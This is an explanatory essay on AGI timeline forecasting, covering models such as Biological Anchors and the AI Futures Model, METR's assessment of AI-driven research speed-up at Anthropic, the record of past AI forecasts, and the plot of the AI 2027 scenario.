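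The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the whole model depended on chips continuing to get cheaper, and briefly added that the forecast of algorithmic progress looked weak. The second criticism proved to be the better one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used fixed values for crucial quantities like these. If Cotra had used a wide range of possible rates for algorithmic progress, the model would have shown a much larger chance of early AGI. It gave a less than 10 per cent chance that AGI would arrive as early as many forecasters now think most likely.

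### The Direct Approach and GATE

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, uses scaling laws, which relate compute to a language model's loss, instead of biology. The removable part of the loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the best possible ones, and so how easily an ideal judge could tell its writing from a person's. If that part is 0.01 per token (a word or a fragment of one), a judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs on average ln(100) / 0.01, or about 460 tokens. Reducing it tenfold, to 0.001, raises the number of tokens needed to about 4,600.

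A forecaster can then choose a length of text, such as a scientific paper, and calculate how much compute a model needs to imitate one convincingly. The result is best treated as an upper limit, since an AI might do excellent research while writing in a way that no human would. It also depends strongly on the scaling law. If the exponent α is 0.15, a text ten times as long requires nearly five million times as much compute. The method also assumes that a model that imitates existing papers well enough could make discoveries that none of them contain.

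In Biological Anchors and the Direct Approach, the forecaster has to guess how much will be spent on compute. GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, calculates this spending within a model of the whole economy. Investment in chips and research produces AI that can do more tasks, which raises output and makes further investment worthwhile. This lets economists study how automation would affect wages and growth as well as when it would occur. But GATE still needs an assumption about how much effective compute would automate every task, so that threshold remains uncertain. It also assumes that investors foresee the returns from automation, whereas real investors disagree about them, and the spending it calculates can be much higher than companies would actually risk.

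### When AI speeds up AI research

In 2023 Davidson published a model that added a feedback loop to Cotra's approach. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in AI research, so researchers find better algorithms sooner and effective compute grows faster. Davidson measured the speed of takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. If the second requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first, and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, takeoff lasts four years, or two if automation doubles the average growth rate.

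Whether AI research on AI keeps accelerating progress depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling efficiency doubles the rate of research. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 79 per cent as long as the one before, and progress accelerates until it reaches some physical limit. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the one before, and progress slows down even though AI has replaced every human researcher. Economists can estimate *r* from past progress, but that progress came from both human researchers and growing amounts of compute, so the estimates may not apply when only AI labour is growing.

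Adding the feedback loop moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's newer figures for compute and algorithms, and the date moved to 2030. In this model, updating those figures changed the date more than adding the feedback loop did.

### The April 2025 model and titotal's critique

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, came with a timelines model that forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This milestone is slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder in the same team's later work. One version of the model extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon, and the other added up estimates of the obstacles that would remain once AI systems had mastered an existing set of research tasks. The two versions had medians in 2027 and 2028.

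In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique, much of it about the "superexponential" curve to which the authors gave a lot of weight in the first version. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the infinitely many later doublings take only 40.5 more months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

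The effect on a forecast is large. Take a target of 2,000 hours and two possible starting horizons:

| Starting horizon | Constant doublings of 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 49 months | 31 months |
| 1 second | 102 months | 41 months |

Starting 3,600 times further back adds more than four years if the doubling time is constant, but ten months on the superexponential curve. As titotal pointed out, the shape of the curve largely determined the forecast, and the measured abilities of current AI systems hardly affected it. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's historical data badly, and that a graph the authors had circulated did not show the curve their model used.

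The authors accepted several of these points and corrected the model, which moved its dates later. They continued to defend faster-than-exponential growth, partly because an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, and partly because they thought going from one-year to two-year tasks should require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. These are good reasons to expect growth to become faster than exponential at some point, but they do not show when or how sharply, and the model's dates depended on both.

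The two sides also disagreed about what such models are for. Titotal objected to people making major life decisions based on a weakly supported model, and the authors replied that people have to base those decisions on some view of the future, even if only an intuition. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a personal median of 2030 for the superhuman coder, later than both versions of the model gave, because of the chance that the model was flawed or had left something out. In July 2025, after the corrections and a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, Lifland moved the median for AGI from 2031 to 2033.

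### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced the April model at the end of 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages: AI automates coding, then it automates "research taste", and then an intelligence explosion may follow. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. In simplified form, the main equations are

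effective compute = training compute × S

research effort = taste × F(coding labour, experiment compute)

S ∝ (total research effort so far)^r

where *S* is software efficiency and *r* has the same meaning as before. The function *F* determines how far extra programmers, human or artificial, can make up for a shortage of chips to run experiments on. As effective compute rises, AI contributes more coding labour and better taste, which increases research effort and so raises *S* faster.

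Taste multiplies everything else, so its parameters strongly affect how quickly progress accelerates after coding is automated. The authors estimate that a top researcher's taste gives about a fourfold advantage over a median researcher's. They disagree about how quickly AI's taste improves as its other abilities grow. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated this slope at 3, Brendan Halstead at 2.69 and Lifland at 2.3. Lifland had raised his estimate from 2.1 because of evidence from a forthcoming evaluation.

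The model also needs an estimate of how capable AI must be to count as an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. At first the authors based this estimate on METR's time horizon, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that nobody knows what horizon would be enough. In August they added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

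The simplest uplift forecast assumes that AI's contribution, measured as uplift minus one, grows exponentially. (An uplift of one means AI provides no help.) Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess over one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Under these estimates, the excess grows from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

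This method has a clearer target, but its starting point is disputed. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the average answer was 4. The same calculation gives spring 2030 for an uplift of 1.04 and September 2027 for an uplift of 4.

Revenue is easier to measure but less informative about research. The leading company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The authors extend this relationship to guess what revenue would accompany an Automated Coder. A company could also increase its revenue by using more of its chips to serve customers, without improving its best model.

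The authors then adjust the model's output for things it leaves out. Their median dates for the Automated Coder moved steadily earlier during 2026:

| Forecaster | Start of 2026 | April | August | 80% interval in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
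| Halstead | not published | not published | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

Much of the move in April came from new data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 because of METR's revised measurements and new AI systems. But Kokotajlo also cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

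In August, Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave almost the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the uncertain parameters in each method. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them. The August version also began to account for the time needed to train a new model before better algorithms are of any benefit, which made takeoff somewhat slower. Lifland and Halstead still thought the results were too certain, and Halstead lowered the model's 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent.

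### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The central quantity in these models is how much AI speeds up AI research, which is hard to observe from outside a company. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine it from the inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

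METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is a 1.9-fold speed-up on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The 95 per cent interval for that estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

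Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that the difference may arise because the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR also guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

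The redacted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic explained that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR described much of it as open to several plausible interpretations.

There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It took no payment, although it received free use of Anthropic's models, and it openly criticised the extent of the redactions. It also disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. However, METR noted that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions.

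### From a doubling to a 2027 forecast

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the assessment implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This figure follows if AI's share is measured on a logarithmic scale, because 80 per cent of a doubling is then 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been under 4 per cent in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

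The authors responded by moving their dates much earlier. Kokotajlo had previously given an even chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. Now all of the authors expected it to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. They based the new dates on several calculations:

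| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the rising automation of research tasks at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

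The last method uses the model's many simulated futures, each with different parameter values. The authors discarded the simulations that did not show the right speed-up in November 2026 and looked at when SAR arrived in the rest. But few simulations remain, and they tend to be extreme in other ways. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which they thought realistic, SAR arrived later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 is less steep than the rise in most of the simulations they had kept.

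The other methods avoid this problem, but several depend on data from Anthropic, so those could all be wrong if Anthropic's recent year was unusual. The paper also acknowledges that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

### The bottleneck objection

A researcher with an AI assistant can write code faster but still has to wait for experiments to finish. If experiments are the main constraint, faster coding should have little effect on overall progress. The function *F* in the AI Futures Model represents this constraint, and economists have several standard forms for it. Suppose the amount of experiment compute stays the same while coding labour increases tenfold. In the Cobb-Douglas form with equal weights, useful experimental work increases by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times. In a form where labour and compute substitute for each other less easily, such as

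F = 1 / (0.5/labour + 0.5/compute)

the same increase in labour raises it only 1.8 times, and even infinite labour could never do more than double it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used the first form to work backwards from METR's estimate. If training compute and software each normally contribute half of AI progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If software normally contributes two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra used a range of two to three times. Because the speed of software progress scales with the square root of effective labour, this requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raised this to perhaps ten times, because faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff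 informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

Twelve is close to ten, but this does not strongly support the calculation, because self-reports of productivity are unreliable and the square root assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. If the two substitute poorly for each other, as in the second form, AI labour could not have tripled the pace of software progress without a large increase in experiment compute. Anyone who accepts that form should therefore doubt METR's estimate or AI's share of it, or else conclude that experiment compute limits progress less than they had thought.

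In a 2026 post on researchers' productivity at Anthropic, METR's Thomas Kwa offered a separate test, based on an eightfold increase in the company's code output. If programmers used to spend half their time on coding, and every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, total code could at most have doubled, far less than the actual increase. Under the Cobb-Douglas form, the eightfold increase implies a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' productivity. But the extra code might be wordier or less useful, and if half of it is padding, the gain falls to twofold. One reader suggested that engineers might now be testing many more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR share his conclusion.

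Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence against the objection, since METR could see what constrained Anthropic's research. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors.) A company could also go a year without a bottleneck and then hit one, for example when AI generates good ideas faster than the available chips can test them.

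### What the miss shows about the model

An event given a 4 per cent chance should happen about one time in 25, so a single miss does not refute the AI Futures Model. This miss is more serious than most at those odds, however, because few changes in AI research in the short time between mid-August and early November could have raised the speed-up from a modest level to 1.7. If METR is right, most of the error was probably in the estimate of how much AI was already helping in August.

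Others had made the same error. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates Kokotajlo had partly relied on, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The people with the best models and those using informal judgement had mostly seen the same public evidence, which did not include what was happening inside Anthropic.

Alternatively, the model may have been closer to the truth than METR was. If the figure for all developers, 1.4, is a better measure of the acceleration, attributing 80 per cent of it to AI gives a speed-up of about 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's range. A forecaster who believed the model's 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 would take this possibility seriously. If METR was five times as likely to report what it did when the speed-up was that large as when it was smaller, the report would raise the chance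 from 4 per cent to only about 17 per cent.

Lifland and colleagues' much larger change of mind makes sense only if they trusted METR's judgement more than their own model. That is reasonable, since METR had seen the internal data and the model had had little testing. But the 2027 dates now depend heavily on METR's assessment, which they call the biggest single influence on their forecasts, and its strongest evidence is secret. Their attempt to find out which part of the model failed was "highly preliminary" and did not establish whether the model needs different parameter values or different equations. This matters for the forecast because filtering the old simulations corrects only the parameters.

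## How past AI forecasts compare with what happened

Nobody can yet score a forecast that gives AGI a median date of 2047, but some predicted dates have already passed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Forecasts of nearer milestones provide much more evidence, because there are many of them and most have clear criteria. Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue, while well-known people in the field have often been too early in predicting when AI would take over jobs.

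### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level. The other two test recognition of videos and of images altered to fool the system. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions and competed for $5,000 per benchmark.

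Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results. The forecasters had expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9 to 12.7 per cent, but it rose to 50.3 per cent, about what they had expected for 2025. They had expected 57 per cent on MMLU, and the result was 68 per cent. They had considered scores this high extremely unlikely on both benchmarks. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than they expected, and resistance to altered images improved somewhat more slowly.

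A model called Minerva set the MATH record, and its results came out on the day of the deadline. A day earlier the record was about 7 per cent, so the same forecast would have been slightly too high. The size of the miss was therefore partly luck, but the forecasters had still given almost no probability to such a jump. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which may explain some of their overconfidence. Steinhardt also bought a separate forecast from the Samotsvety team, which had no such limit but gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH record would be above 50.3 per cent by 2026.

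Steinhardt then made public forecasts for June 2023, and these were much more accurate. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6 per cent, fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated MMLU again. Two results are too few to establish that anyone is well calibrated, and the MATH result also depended on the rules. One research team's method scored about 10 points higher on MATH but did not count because the team had trained on data that the rules excluded. If it had counted, Steinhardt's MATH forecast would have been too low instead of slightly too high.

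### Experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested experts and superforecasters on some of the same benchmarks. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

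| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, possibly in part because they followed AI news more closely. In the tournament's opening stage, superforecasters were 95 per cent sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55 per cent, when Minerva had just scored 50 per cent. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may simply have heard about Minerva before making their forecasts.

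The same participants were too optimistic about green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. General pessimism about technology therefore does not explain their low forecasts for AI. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasts beat a simple extension of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend either.

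Results from an earlier set of Metaculus questions were more mixed. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions and found no overall bias, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Some of these measures had little to do with AI progress, such as the total computing power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions closed before ChatGPT could have had much effect on the answers.

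### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

The website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. They were hardly typical, since half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Start of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
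| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

This group's short-term forecasts were fairly good, though outsiders might suspect its members of hype. The forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The group did less well at forecasting danger, giving only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which OpenAI did. Many had doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

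LEAP's experts underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. In late 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The test's questions change over time, but lower scores on a later, harder set would not affect this comparison, because the forecast was for the highest score.

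In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and his own with what had happened. He had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's 80 per cent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours still looked about right in October. Of the five formal forecasts he reviewed, three were within his stated range and two were much too slow.

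Todd gives two reasons for the errors. He had assumed that AI would improve at a rate about halfway between the trend before 2024 and the faster one since, but the faster trend continued. He also had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20.

The LEAP panel also predicted when AI would beat a score set by superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment reports that the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026, five months after these forecasts appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled humans. The forecasts were about beating the superforecasters' score, so a tie does not settle them. In a separate Metaculus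 contest that summer, ten professional forecasters still led the ten best AI systems, but by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Their lead had been 20 points a year earlier.

### Famous mathematical problems

In December 2024, AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematical problem, which is their largest known forecasting error. OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, and Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

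The researchers' median of 2054 is compatible with some chance of success by 2026. If the chance of success is the same each year and totals 50 per cent by 2054, it is about 4 per cent for the first 21 months. Todd, who expected faster progress than most people did, gave a similar estimate of 7 per cent by December 2027. A year before the announcement, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts an easier version of the question, which counted substantial help from AI as well as a complete solution. They gave it a 60 per cent chance by 2040. Todd names former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

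The researchers' other forecasts have held up better. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 researcher survey and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. By then, AI had started writing school essays but still could not fold laundry. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues will soon allow a similar check, because researchers gave several milestones at least an even chance of being reached by 2028.

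### Revenue, jobs and growth

Forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue by more than they underestimated most benchmark scores. AI Digest's readers expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the current rate extended over a full year) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But Epoch AI calculates that even if they had started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed revenue would triple, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

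Revenue forecasts were again too low in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that *AI 2027* had predicted faster progress than occurred on most measured quantities. But the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The only forecast Todd thinks may prove too high is his own estimate of $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of 2026.

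Faster revenue growth has not produced large effects on employment or economic growth, and most of the forecasters Todd reviewed had correctly expected none by now. Revenue could grow quickly without such effects because $100 billion is only about a thousandth of world output. AI Digest's readers, however, overestimated AI's effect on public opinion. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did.

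Predictions that AI would replace particular workers have a worse record. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. But the number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to figures collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). This growth shows that Hinton's advice was bad, but the figures do not measure how well AI reads scans, because hospitals can employ more radiologists even while software takes over part of their work.

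### Company leaders' missed dates

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that tracks prominent predictions, had graded five of its eleven. The only success was a prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the site credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The four failures were Hinton's prediction, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code.

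Todd judges company leaders much less harshly. He finds that they were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they predicted within six months usually happened within six to 18 months. The verdicts differ mainly because the website counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure, while Todd counts it as roughly right. Todd's standard makes sense for judging whether someone understands where AI is going, but an employer deciding whom to hire this year would be misled by a prediction that takes three times as long as promised to come true.

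The website also chooses the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be bold ones with early dates. A more cautious forecast, such as Yann LeCun's that human-level AI is about a decade away, cannot be confirmed for years. One success in five is therefore a poor estimate of how often company leaders are right in general.

### Whether benchmark misses mean that AGI timelines are too long

Because the questions overlap, the misses give less support than their number suggests to the common conclusion that AGI will also come sooner than forecasters expect. If the Persuasion Tournament's four AI outcomes had been independent, the experts' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But the same improvements in language models helped to produce all four. If the other three outcomes were certain to happen whenever the least likely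 one did, the chance of all four would be 8.6 per cent on the experts' forecasts and 2.3 per cent on the superforecasters'. The experts may therefore have been only moderately unlucky, but the superforecasters' forecasts are harder to defend. The contests are not independent of each other either, because MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the tournament, and FrontierMath appears in both LEAP and the AI Digest survey.

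Scoring forecasts early can also make good forecasters seem to have underestimated progress. If they correctly give each of 100 milestones a 20 per cent chance of arriving within four years and a 50 per cent chance within ten, about 20 will have arrived after four years, all at least six years before their median dates. Anyone who reviewed only those 20 would think the forecasters had badly underestimated progress. The Navier–Stokes result is open to this objection, since that forecast is discussed because the event came so early. Forecasts of a score on a fixed date avoid the problem, because they can be checked on that date whether progress is fast or slow. Most of the benchmark misses came from forecasts of this kind, so early scoring cannot explain those misses.

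It is harder to infer from benchmark results when AGI will arrive. Someone in 2022 might have expected AI to master the main benchmarks in ten years and to reach AGI 15 years after that, in 2047. If the first stage takes only five years and the second still takes 15, AGI arrives in 2042. If the second stage also takes half as long as expected, AGI arrives in 2034. The benchmark results show that the estimate for the first stage was too long, but not whether the estimate for the second stage is too.

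People who expect AGI late often disagree with those who expect it sooner about what benchmark scores imply for AGI, not about what the scores will be. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take several decades. Eli Lifland expects it much sooner, and a crucial difference between the two is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. Someone with Erdil's view could predict every benchmark score correctly and have no reason to change their timeline.

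The revenue figures are some evidence that the second stage is also moving quickly, because customers pay for useful work rather than test scores. This evidence is limited, because a company can earn a lot from AI that helps with some tasks and still be far from AI that can do nearly all of them. Employment and economic growth do not yet help settle the question, because people who expected AGI early and people who expected it late mostly agreed that the effects would be small by now.

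Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes, so an error in 2022 does not show that a forecast made in 2026 underestimates the pace of progress. Steinhardt's forecasts improved within a year of the first MATH result, and Todd says his became more accurate after he corrected his two mistakes at the end of 2025. Adjusting a forecast for an old error that it already allows for would count the same evidence twice.

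### From short-range to long-range accuracy

So far, forecasters' short-term accuracy has not shown whose AGI dates to trust, because accurate forecasters do not agree about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the tournament participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Those with later dates scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

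These results do not prove that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions. The tournament's scores come from only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, and luck could hide a real connection. Prieto found no strong evidence that Metaculus forecasts made about two years ahead were less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. This is mildly encouraging, but a forecast of AGI in 2050 covers a period about twelve times as long as two years.

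More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent. A "yes" would strongly favour the experts, but a "no" would hardly distinguish the two groups, because both thought it very likely.

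## Detailed scenarios written by researchers: AI 2027 and others

A scenario such as *AI 2027* (2025) can include how governments and rival companies would respond to the developments it predicts, which a forecast of one benchmark score or one company's revenue leaves out. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. Kokotajlo had published a shorter scenario in 2021, and The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reports that he also wrote detailed internal accounts at OpenAI of how a race to AGI might unfold.

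### How the authors wrote AI 2027

The authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing forwards until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the result and did it again. Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, had already justified this method by noting that most storytellers start with an ending and arrange events to reach it. Writing forwards requires each event to have a cause among the events before it, though authors still have expectations about the ending.

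AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players took the roles of companies and governments and decided what each would do. More than 100 people commented on drafts. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging, and Lifland told AXRP that the rewrite probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

Five background forecasts accompany the scenario, covering computing power, security, the goals AI systems might have, the date of the first superhuman coder, and the speed of takeoff after that. According to Lifland, the team finished the compute forecast early and used its figures in the story. The work on timelines and takeoff came later, when moving events to 2028 or halving the speed of takeoff would have meant a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast affected the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise these two forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning.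 The errors that critics later found in the timelines model therefore weakened the published case for 2027, but the date had come largely from Kokotajlo's judgement.

Choosing the most likely event at every step can also produce an unlikely story. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. An author who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, even though there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027. The team tried to correct for this, but Lifland thinks they probably still included too few strange events.

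The authors pointed out in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 was their most likely date, not their median, but the speed of the takeoff was roughly their median guess. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks within 2027. They thought this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

### The story and its two endings

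The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads its rivals by three to nine months. In 2025 it sells AI agents that are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026, AI assistance makes its algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster. China begins to merge its AI projects in mid-2026. In February 2027 it steals the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model.

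The takeoff starts the next month, when Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments still take time and computing power. By June it is ten times as fast. The authors assume that algorithms normally account for half of AI progress and growing compute for the other half, so speeding up algorithmic progress tenfold makes overall progress about five times as fast. A Superhuman AI Researcher follows in August, and superintelligence arrives in December.

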